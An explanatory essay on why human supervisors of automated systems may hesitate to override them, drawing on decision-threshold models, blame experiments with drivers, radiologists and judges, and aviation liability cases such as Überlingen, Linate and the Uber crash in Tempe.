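If a missed intervention and a wrong one would do equal harm, the supervisor should intervene when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a missed intervention would do nine times as much harm as a wrong one, a probability above 10 per cent that the machine is wrong is enough.

Now suppose the supervisor also expects to pay a personal price for each error, such as blame, guilt or damage to a career. Call this b_o for a missed intervention and b_c for a wrong one. The threshold becomes:

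(H_c + b_c) / (H_c + b_c + H_o + b_o)

These invented numbers illustrate the effect when both harms equal 1:

| Personal cost of a wrong intervention (b_c) | Personal cost of a missed intervention (b_o) | Probability needed to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |

In the second row, a supervisor who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the machine is wrong will let it run, even though the expected harm is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for an override. Once the personal consequences are included, the supervisor expects to lose 0.9 by leaving the machine alone and 1.2 by overriding it. In the third row, the supervisor will instead override machines that are probably right.

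A supervisor can be too reluctant to intervene even if an employer punishes missed and wrong interventions equally. Suppose a wrong intervention does 1 unit of harm, a missed one does 9, and either error brings the supervisor 5 units of blame. If the supervisor weighs only harm, intervening is worthwhile once the probability that it is needed exceeds 1/10, or 0.10. Adding blame raises that threshold to 6/20, or 0.30. The threshold would stay at 0.10 only if blame were proportional to harm.

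### The cost of contradicting a recommendation

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) formally models people who depart from a machine's advice. In its main example, an algorithm recommends whether a judge should release or jail a defendant, and the judge and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks. A judge who makes the wrong decision suffers an extra loss, on top of the harm itself, only if the judge went against the recommendation.

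In the notation above, b_o is zero and b_c is the extra loss. If both harms equal 1 and the extra loss is 2, the judge will depart from the recommendation only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 75 per cent.

The recommendation gives the judge information, which improves the decision, but it also makes the judge lose more by choosing the option it advises against. The larger this extra loss, the more often the judge follows the recommendation. If the loss is large enough, the judge departs from the recommendation only when practically certain, and so leaves unused much of what they know about the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can do more harm than the information does good, so that the judge would decide better with no recommendation. They suggest that algorithms should sometimes withhold a recommendation when they are unsure.

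The extra loss could come from an institution. For example, a doctor facing a malpractice claim may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose the judge compares every outcome with the result of following the recommendation, and counts losses twice as heavily as gains. The extra loss then equals the harm, and with equal harms the threshold rises to 0.67, even if nobody else learns of the mistake.

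The extra loss may be smaller when the person departs from the recommendation out of caution. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against a computer's advice is unlikely to be sued. Similarly, a supervisor who can safely stop a production line may worry less about being wrong than one who must take over a moving aircraft.

Blame for errors cannot explain why someone who is certain that the machine is wrong would hold back, because that person does not expect the override to be an error. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty, d, for any departure from the recommendation, whether right or wrong. The threshold is then (H_c + d) / (H_c + H_o). If d is larger than H_o, the person will never depart from the recommendation, even when certain that it is wrong. An employer could create such a penalty by investigating every override, including those that prevented an accident.

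This is theory, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite evidence from Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. The model is also about advice, whereas someone who overrides a running machine has to both contradict it and act, so omission bias could add to the reluctance.

### Feeling less in control

Automation may also weaken a supervisor's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured this sense using intentional binding, an illusion in which a deliberate action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are.

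*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to steer it away from conflicts. They chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. They then estimated the time between pressing the button and receiving feedback that the manoeuvre had worked. The experimenters tested four levels of automation. Participants thought the gap was longer when more of the process was automated, which suggests that they felt less like the cause of the result. Berberian and colleagues found that the time estimates were related to participants' direct judgements of their own control.

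A weak sense of agency could make a supervisor reluctant to intervene. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that people's sense of agency is linked to how responsible they feel and how much they regret an outcome. A supervisor who feels little control over a machine may therefore expect to feel little guilt when it fails, which would lower b_o. Overriding the machine would make the result feel like the supervisor's own again.

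There is much less evidence for the last step, that feeling less in control makes supervisors hold back. Participants in the flight task were resolving conflicts, not deciding whether to overrule a machine that might be wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which drivers' sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control after a problem. This result counts against a simple link, although the study measured what drivers intended to do and not what they would do on the road.

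### Does a duty to act remove the bias?

The main objection to explaining reluctance by omission bias is that supervisors have a duty to intervene. In the tennis story, some students excused John's silence because he had no special duty to protect his opponent. In another story, a witness could clear an innocent driver, and some of the students who thought silence was as bad as lying said the witness had a duty to tell the truth. A supervisor seems more like the witness, since stepping in is part of the job.

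Some evidence supports this objection. Ritov and Baron cite an earlier study in which people showed the opposite of omission bias when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) discuss the view that people judge the same behaviour differently depending on a person's role and what others expect of someone in that role. They report that Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, found support for the related claim that people hold authorities more responsible than those of lower status.

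A professional role does not always remove the bias toward doing nothing. In the brain damage experiment, people considered the decision as a patient, as a physician treating one patient and as a public health official deciding for many. Across cases in which acting and doing nothing were equally often the riskier option, they rated doing nothing 14 points higher as the patient, 11 as the physician and 23 as the official, on a scale from −100 to 100. The differences between the roles were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that professional responsibility reduced the bias. The participants were only imagining these jobs, though, and real professionals have training and colleagues to remind them of their duties.

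A supervisor's duties can also conflict. An employer may expect the supervisor to step in when the machine is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, without providing a reliable way to tell the difference. In the threshold formula, a duty to intervene raises b_o, while a duty to follow the automation raises b_c. If the first effect is stronger, the supervisor may intervene too readily. A responsibility asymmetry therefore need not favour inaction, and only measurements of how people blame supervisors can show whether it does.

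Accountability can also improve a supervisor's work. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Automation*, by Prével and Lo Bue, describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which some participants had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. These participants missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than the other participants. Being accountable for the whole result gave them a reason to avoid both errors.

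### Good reasons to wait

Some supervisors hold back because they doubt their own judgement, and they may be right to. Suppose a machine is wrong in ten of every 1,000 cases. A supervisor suspects a problem in nine of those ten, but also suspects a problem in 99 of the 990 cases the machine gets right. Only nine of the supervisor's 108 suspicions, about 8 per cent, are correct. If a missed intervention and a wrong one do equal harm, the supervisor should usually trust the machine, despite being good at spotting its mistakes. If a missed intervention does 20 times as much harm, intervening is justified whenever the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds about 5 per cent, so the supervisor should act on every suspicion.

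Waiting for better evidence can be reasonable while there is still time to act, but people sometimes wait for information they cannot get. Ritov and Baron told participants that only certain children were at risk from a vaccine's side effects and that no test could identify them. The overall risk had not changed, but 12 of 20 people became less willing to vaccinate and only two became more willing. Supervisors could make the same mistake if they put off a decision until they know why a machine is behaving strangely, when the display cannot show the reason.

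Supervisors may also doubt that they can do the job by hand. The threshold formula applies only if an override always works when the machine is wrong. If it works only half the time, the benefit of stepping in is halved, and the threshold becomes H_c / (H_c + 0.5 × H_o). With equal harms, this is 0.67, the same as in the example where the supervisor feared blame for a wrong intervention. Two supervisors could therefore wait equally long, one to protect their career and the other because they might make things worse by taking over clumsily. Protection from blame would help only the first, while the second would need practice at flying the aircraft or running the plant by hand.

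## Who gets blamed for a wrong intervention and for a missed one?

To test whether people blame supervisors more for a wrong intervention than for a missed one, researchers have described accidents to members of the public and asked how much each party was to blame. Many of these experiments involve cars, because most people can imagine a driver who has to watch an automated system and take over from it.

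### A car with two drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared the two errors directly in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their stories, a primary driver steers the car, and a secondary driver monitors the primary driver and steps in to correct mistakes. Either driver can be a human or a machine. A human monitoring a machine driver is in much the same position as someone using Tesla's Autopilot.

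Each participant read two stories that ended with the car killing a pedestrian. In the wrong intervention, the primary driver kept to a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the missed intervention, the primary driver kept heading towards the pedestrian, and the secondary driver decided not to swerve into the next lane, although swerving would have saved the pedestrian. The missed intervention is closer to reluctance than complacency, because the secondary driver chose not to act. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how far each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The researchers analysed both ratings together.

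In the first study, 786 participants in the United States mostly blamed a wrong intervention on the secondary driver, who had made the only mistake. Making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made little difference. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, participants rated humans about 17 points higher than machines.

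The published statistics also allow a comparison that matters more for supervisors, between a human secondary driver's ratings after each error. For a wrong intervention, the statistical model starts at 18.7 points for a machine that made no mistake. It adds 2.1 points if the driver is human and 64.3 for making the mistake, for a total of 85.1. For a missed intervention, it starts at 60.5 points for a machine that was the primary driver, adds 16.9 if the driver is human and subtracts 1.8 if the driver is secondary, for a total of 75.6. The same method gives these predictions for the first three studies:

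| Secondary driver | Error | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Wrong intervention | 85 | 82 | 38 |
| Human | Missed intervention | 76 | 68 | 41 |
| Machine | Wrong intervention | 83 | 79 | 39 |
| Machine | Missed intervention | 59 | 51 | 38 |

In the first study, people blamed a human supervisor heavily for both errors, and only slightly more for the wrong intervention. That gap would hardly change a decision. If both errors did equal harm, a supervisor who cared only about these ratings would override the system when the chance of being right was above 53 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. With the second study's ratings, the threshold would be 55 per cent.

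Omission bias may not explain even this gap. After a wrong intervention, only the human had made a mistake, but after a missed one the machine was also at fault. In the third study, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the mistake was to hit the five, and the gap was slightly reversed.

These predictions are approximate. The first study's model combines four types of car, including some with two human drivers or two machine drivers. It predicts a rating of 59 for a machine secondary driver that fails to intervene, but the average was 53 when the primary driver was human. The second study's figures are probably a better guide, because they cover only cars with one human and one machine. In that study, the gap for a human supervisor is 14 points, which is larger but still modest.

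The gap is much wider for machines, at 24 points in the first study and 28 in the second. A carmaker whose emergency system can override the driver therefore has more reason than a human supervisor to fear a wrong intervention.

People also blame a machine less when a human supervises it. In the first study, participants gave a machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian an average blame rating of 68 when both drivers were machines. When the secondary driver was human, the steering machine's rating fell to 57, although it had behaved the same way. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers may learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine takes the blame. This would be a poor strategy for a human whose job is to monitor the machine, since participants blamed such a person heavily for doing nothing.

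People may blame the human more than the machine when both fail, but this is less certain. The difference in blame was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but 11 in a fourth, which presented the missed intervention as a news article. A fifth study repeated this with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, and the difference fell below three points. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes research led by Peng Liu in which people were instead more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer.

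### When intervening is difficult

People make some allowance for difficulty when they assign blame. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 317 people five stories each about a human or machine driver whose mistake caused a crash. Some situations were simple, some were complex and required more skill, and some were novel, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. On a 100-point scale, blame averaged about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

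Participants also blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. This is compatible with the results for shared control, because each driver in these stories was alone, so the machine had no human supervisor to draw blame away from it.

Another online experiment tested a difficulty that comes from supervision itself. The 238 people in the final analysis read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, had been using the car's entertainment system, or had drifted into thinking about something else, such as dinner.

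Participants recognised that distracted drivers knew less about the situation and so were less able to take over, but still gave them about ten points more blame than attentive drivers. They put about as much blame on a driver whose mind had wandered as on one who had chosen to use the entertainment system. In every version, they blamed the car and its manufacturer far less than the driver. Some argued that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known what that involved.

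This argument is convincing for a driver who chooses to use a screen, but much weaker for one whose mind wanders, because nobody can stay fully attentive through hours of uneventful monitoring. Most participants rarely or never drove partly automated cars, so they may not have known how hard it is to supervise one.

The result also weakens the argument that missing a failure is safer for a supervisor's reputation than intervening wrongly. However, blame for inattention can only influence what supervisors do before their attention fails, such as putting away a phone or asking for a break, because they won't override a machine if they haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

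### Contradicting an AI that was right

A radiologist who reads scans with AI must decide whether to accept its findings, even though there is no machine to take control from. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* on how jurors might judge that decision. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the two cases they used. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and another group of 682 read about a missed cancer. In both cases the radiologist was being sued, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

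The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of a case. The experimenters varied only whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and what participants knew about its errors. The table shows the percentage of participants who sided against the radiologist.

| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0 | 63.5 |
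| AI also missed it, and 1 per cent of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI found the problem | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI found it, and 50 per cent of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

In the brain case, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist contradicted a correct AI than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was 50 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

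Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient. In the brain case, the extra blame for contradicting the AI disappeared once participants knew half of its positive findings were wrong. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives Bernstein's explanation that people often think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

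This information arguably should not have helped the radiologist so much. If half of the positive findings are wrong, each one still means an even chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to look again. An operator would have a much better excuse for ignoring an alarm that is real only once in sixty times, as in the warning system described earlier.

Blame also depended on how the radiologist used the AI. In a 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had missed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

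The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, and the radiologist who looked twice had missed the bleeding twice. Participants may have taken the first reading as evidence of care and independent judgement, but the experiment did not test their reasons. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that such changes to radiologists' work have costs. It also quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, who thinks radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

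These experiments support the idea that people are blamed more for an error if they contradicted a machine, but they do not show that blame discourages intervention. In the version that drew more blame, the AI indicated a problem and the radiologist found none. The equivalent for a supervisor would be ignoring an alarm, so this kind of blame would encourage the supervisor to act. When a machine gives no alarm, blame could discourage the supervisor from intervening, because intervening would mean contradicting the machine. The experiments did not test that situation, since no radiologist in them wrongly reported a problem that the AI had ruled out.

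### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

Some legal scholars have predicted that judges will follow algorithms to protect themselves. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can put some of the blame on it, but one who rejected the advice has to explain why. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this prediction on three samples of US adults.

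Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The judge had either decided alone, followed advice to grant probation, or rejected advice to send the driver to prison. In the first study, which combined two of the samples, the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer, or both.

Participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm about 9 per cent more than a judge who had decided alone, and blamed one who had rejected it about 6 per cent more. The difference between following and rejecting was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

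A second study, with 1,423 people, again found no significant difference in blame between following and rejecting the algorithm. The small increases in blame compared with deciding alone were no longer significant either. However, when the judge rejected the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts gave about 33 per cent more blame than those with the least. People who distrusted experts apparently thought it reasonable for a judge to ignore the algorithm.

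Other participants blamed the judge more for following the algorithm, because they thought the judge had given up their own responsibility. This would mean that people can see following a machine as negligent, but Ozer and colleagues treat the explanation cautiously because their analysis could have confused it with other causes.

Real judges respond to recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges usually decided within a few minutes, after a court officer described the case by telephone. The officer could also tell them whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, although judges could override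 it by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

After the change, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from about 31 per cent. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. The algorithm calculated risk in the same way before and after the change, and judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation seems to have affected their decisions in some way other than by informing them about risk.

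The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To separate the effects of the two changes, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, before and after the law. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off, which is only about five or six percentage points because few of them had previously been released this way.

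Albright interprets this as a change in the consequences judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the legislature's recommendation can defend the decision by citing it if that person commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not measure what judges feared. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to explain why they disagreed.

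Judges did not follow the recommendation automatically either. After an increase of 15 points from 31 per cent, they still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that judges in another system overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. A judge whose greatest fear was contradicting an algorithm would rarely release someone it had recommended detaining. These overrides were often unwise, since 90 per cent of the judges who could overrule the algorithm performed worse than it did.

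Public scrutiny can still make judges more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often defendants missed court or committed new offences changed little. The judges evidently cared about how they would look, but detention was both the recommended choice and the one less likely to lead to a scandal, so it is unclear how much they feared contradicting the algorithm.

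### Why do the results differ?

The results for judges' behaviour and for public opinion can both be right. Judges may follow an algorithm because they expect it to protect them from blame, even if the public would blame them just as much. They may also have in mind critics more hostile than the average survey participant, such as a political opponent or a local newspaper.

It is harder to explain why contradicting a machine brought more blame on radiologists than on judges. One likely reason is that the two machines did different jobs. The AI flagged bleeding that was on the scan, so the radiologist could have found it by looking properly. The judge had to predict what a defendant would do, and a sensible prediction can turn out wrong. People may therefore see the radiologist's mistake as carelessness and the judge's as bad luck.

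People may also expect different things from judges and radiologists. Some participants thought a judge's job was to exercise personal judgement, and blamed a judge who seemed to let an algorithm decide. A radiologist who checks an AI's finding is still using professional judgement, and few people would object if the radiologist then agreed with it.

Another difference is that mock jurors had to choose between the patient and the radiologist, whereas participants in the judge experiments rated blame on a ten-point scale. When people are nearly undecided, a small change in opinion can switch their choice between two options. Many jurors may have been nearly undecided, since the case split them almost evenly without AI.

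Most of these results make sense if participants asked whether the operator took reasonable care given what they could have known. This would explain why participants were more lenient towards a driver in a complex situation or a radiologist who had read the scan twice. The driver whose mind wandered is an exception, perhaps because participants thought staying alert was the easy part of the job.

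If this explanation is correct, supervisors' risk of blame depends less on whether they intervened than on whether they can justify their decision. A controller who overrides software because an aircraft is visibly climbing clear can do this. One who acts on a vague suspicion may be just as likely to be right, but will find the decision harder to defend if it turns out badly.

### What onlookers think and what supervisors fear

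The experiments on blame measure the judgements of onlookers, who read a short description of a case and already know the outcome. A supervisor has to act without knowing the outcome, and is influenced by the blame they expect. That expectation may be wrong. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports on an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow advice to give non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people believe.

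The judgement of managers and colleagues may also matter more to a controller than the public's. They know how often the software gives false alerts and how little time there was to act. They may be more forgiving than a stranger, or stricter because they know the procedures. The experiments described here did not measure how controllers or pilots would judge a colleague, or what they expected to happen to them after an error of their own.

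These experiments also leave out harmless errors, which could matter more than the difference between 85 and 76 points. Suppose one missed intervention in ten kills someone, but only one wrong intervention in a hundred does, because most needless overrides cause nothing worse than a delay. If people assign blame only after a death, a missed intervention brings an average of 7.6 points of blame and a wrong one about 0.85. A supervisor who worried only about blame would then override the machine far too readily.

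Employers can reverse that incentive, because they see the harmless errors that the public never hears about. Suppose a manager criticises a supervisor after every wrong intervention, and the criticism bothers the supervisor as much as 10 points of public blame would. A wrong intervention would then bring the supervisor the equivalent of 10.85 points of blame on average, compared with 7.6 for a missed one. The supervisor would have a personal reason to hold back, even though a missed intervention is ten times as likely to kill someone.

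## What do law and professional rules hold the supervisor responsible for?

A court can send a controller to prison, and an employer can end their career. In most legal systems, a person who fails to prevent harm is liable only if they had a duty to act. Supervisors have that duty because of their job, so they can be liable for failing to intervene. In principle, the law judges both missed and wrong interventions by whether the supervisor took reasonable care.

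### The operator, the employer and the maker

The European-funded ALIAS project, which ran in two phases between 2011 and 2016, studied how automation might change liability for air traffic accidents. Marti, Lanzi and colleagues explain in *Liability and automation* that the project began because liability focused almost exclusively on what pilots and controllers did or failed to do, although automation had turned part of their work into supervision.

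*Liabilities and automation in aviation* (Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, 2012) describes the potential liability of controllers, their employers and system manufacturers. A controller whose negligence causes a death may face a manslaughter charge, and the employer can also discipline or dismiss the controller. In theory the controller owes compensation too, but usually only the employer pays unless the controller was reckless. The employer is liable for its staff's negligence and may have to pay even when nobody was negligent. The manufacturer of a defective system is liable to the people the system injures, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

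Organisations therefore pay most of the compensation, which insurance can cover. Criminal punishment falls mainly on individuals, and insurance cannot protect a controller from prison.

The project tested these rules on an imaginary accident. A pilotless cargo aircraft loses contact with its remote pilot, but its software can still follow the planned route, avoid other traffic and land. The controller expects the aircraft to do this safely but moves other aircraft out of its way as a precaution. It lands, fails to slow down and hits an airport building. Contissa and colleagues consider the controller's conduct prudent. If the controller had not moved the other traffic, a court could have found the controller negligent for trusting the technology too much, even though the controller could not change what the aircraft did. A supervisor's duty can therefore include not only overriding the automation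 but also taking any other step that would limit the danger.

Applied to a controller's three main choices, the rules give roughly these results:

| What the controller does | Controller | Employer | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a bad instruction from the system | Liable if a careful controller would have spotted the error | Usually liable | Liable if a defect caused the bad instruction |
| Fails to override a system that is going wrong | Liable if a careful controller would have noticed and acted in time | Usually liable | Liable if a defect caused the failure |
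| Overrides a system that is working properly | Liable if the override was careless, given what the controller knew | Usually liable | Usually not liable, unless poor instructions or a misleading display prompted the override |

Contissa (2011), in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, notes that a user who uses software improperly may bear some or all of the responsibility, so a maker has a reason to present an override as misuse. Contissa also compares the user of an automated system to an employer, who is responsible for an employee's mistakes even without being able to foresee them. This comparison fits the company that bought the system better than the controller, who may have had no say in the purchase.

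Makers can be liable for the way they present information as well as for the information itself. Contissa describes an American case about a chart that pilots used when landing at Las Vegas. The trial judge found the chart defective because its graphics departed so far from the publisher's usual style, not because of its figures. A court could apply the same reasoning to a cockpit display that shows the right number without its unit, like the one in the Strasbourg crash.

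Meeting technical standards does not by itself clear a maker of liability, according to Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2013) in *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM*. The paper presents the ALIAS project's main product, a method called the Legal Case. A team lists the ways a planned system could fail, works out who would be liable for each failure, and then changes the design, the contracts or the insurance. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS Final Project Report*, one aim was to help prevent the unfair treatment of individual operators. The project team later tried the method on a new airborne collision avoidance system and on remotely piloted aircraft.

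### Convictions after two collisions

In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany after a controller and the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) gave one crew opposite instructions. All 71 people on board died. In 2007, a Swiss court tried eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss company that controlled the airspace. The court gave three managers suspended prison sentences and a project leader a suspended fine, and acquitted the other four.

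The court convicted the managers for their own negligence, not the controller's. Contissa and colleagues explain that the managers had failed to staff the workstations properly and had for years tolerated leaving one controller to run two workstations on quiet nights. The project leader, who was on leave that night, had not told neighbouring control centres about maintenance work on the communication lines.

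Contissa and colleagues contrast this verdict with most others, in which judges concentrated on the last person in the chain of events. Here that person was the controller, who could not be tried because a man who lost his wife and children in the collision had killed him in 2004. The verdict shows that managers can be criminally liable for a supervisor's working conditions, but not whether the court would also have convicted the controller.

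An accident at Linate airport in Milan a year earlier had a harsher outcome for the controller. A business jet taxied onto the runway and collided with an airliner, killing 118 people. The airport had no working ground radar and poor runway markings. The trial court sentenced both the controller and the airport director to eight years in prison, the controller for failing to trace the business jet's position. An appeal court cleared the director but not the controller. The lack of radar did not excuse the controller, though the courts also convicted several managers at the air traffic agency.

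The Überlingen collision also led a Barcelona court to order two makers of TCAS to pay about $10.5 million for the deaths of 30 people, because the pilots' guide did not make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller's instructions. The judges did not find enough proof that the software was defective. The case was still under appeal in 2012. If the court's reasoning is right, makers are responsible for telling users when to follow a system as well as for building one that works.

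### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

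One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

This intervention was wrong, and Elish accepts that it made the accident worse. But the operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the readings they did have were misleading. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* nevertheless blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described problems throughout the organisation, but also concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for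 human failures".

Elish shows convincingly that an explanation of an accident can be true and still leave out most of the people who could have prevented it. The idea is harder to use as a test, because someone first has to decide how much control the operator had and how much blame would have been fair. Elish also chose well-known accidents, so they are not evidence of how often operators take the blame for others. The experiments on public blame described earlier give mixed results on this point.

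### The safety driver in Tempe

Elish opens with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and also had to check messages on a dashboard screen and mark events for engineers to review.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and failed to predict her path. It identified the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that it would not brake violently for false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

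In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) describes the late warning as a last-second handover of control, and notes that decades of research show people perform poorly in such handovers. Nobody could have responded usefully to a warning that late, but the driver already had a duty to watch the road before it came. The driver had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

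The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the in-car recordings, which could have revealed drivers using their phones.

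Only the driver faced criminal charges. In 2019, a prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

The crash fits Elish's idea only in part. The driver had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, with a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to use them, and chose to have a programme playing. But Uber had designed a job in which people predictably stop paying attention, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and programmed the car to delay its response. The result is troubling mainly because only the driver was prosecuted. The Swiss court that convicted Skyguide's managers had punished similar decisions.

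### Just culture and the controllers' federation

If every mistake could lead to prosecution, controllers and pilots would have good reason to hide their mistakes, and nobody else would learn from them. Aviation tries to prevent this through a principle called just culture. A 2014 European Union regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish people for "actions, omissions or decisions" in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The definition treats actions and omissions alike, so a controller who reports an honest mistake should be equally safe from punishment whether the mistake was intervening wrongly or failing to intervene.

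The regulation restricts what employers and governments can do with a report, but it leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may still bring charges after a serious accident. The protection is also difficult to apply to supervisors of automation. A supervisor who takes over clumsily after years without practice is acting in keeping with their training, but the training itself may be inadequate. One who rarely checks a very reliable system might be making an honest error, using their time sensibly or being grossly negligent, and the regulation sets no standard for how much checking is enough.

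*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper for the annual conference of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), argues that machine learning will require new definitions of terms such as "honest error" and "gross negligence", but it does not suggest any.

IFATCA's existing policy is that a controller's responsibility should shrink as automation increases and as the controller's ability to intervene decreases. The policy also holds that controllers are not responsible for a loss of separation that results from a resolution advisory (RA). The paper then describes a controller who disregards a system's optional advice, sure that it is wrong, after which two aircraft lose separation. According to the paper, the controller would almost certainly be liable in practice.

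If that is right, controllers would find it easier to defend following the machine than overruling it. A controller who accepted the advice could blame the system, while one who rejected it would have to prove that the advice was bad. However, IFATCA represents controllers and cites no court case for this prediction, and the Linate controller's conviction shows that a controller can go to prison for failing to act. This imbalance is most plausible when the system gave explicit advice and the controller's rejection of it was recorded.

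IFATCA recommends that controllers be free not to use a machine-learning tool until liability is settled. It also proposes a new policy under which controllers must know their duties and accountability for decisions must be clear. Such policies do not bind judges, and IFATCA acknowledges that each state and its legal system will decide who is responsible. It adds that a controller will still feel responsible after an accident even if the programmers turn out to be at fault.

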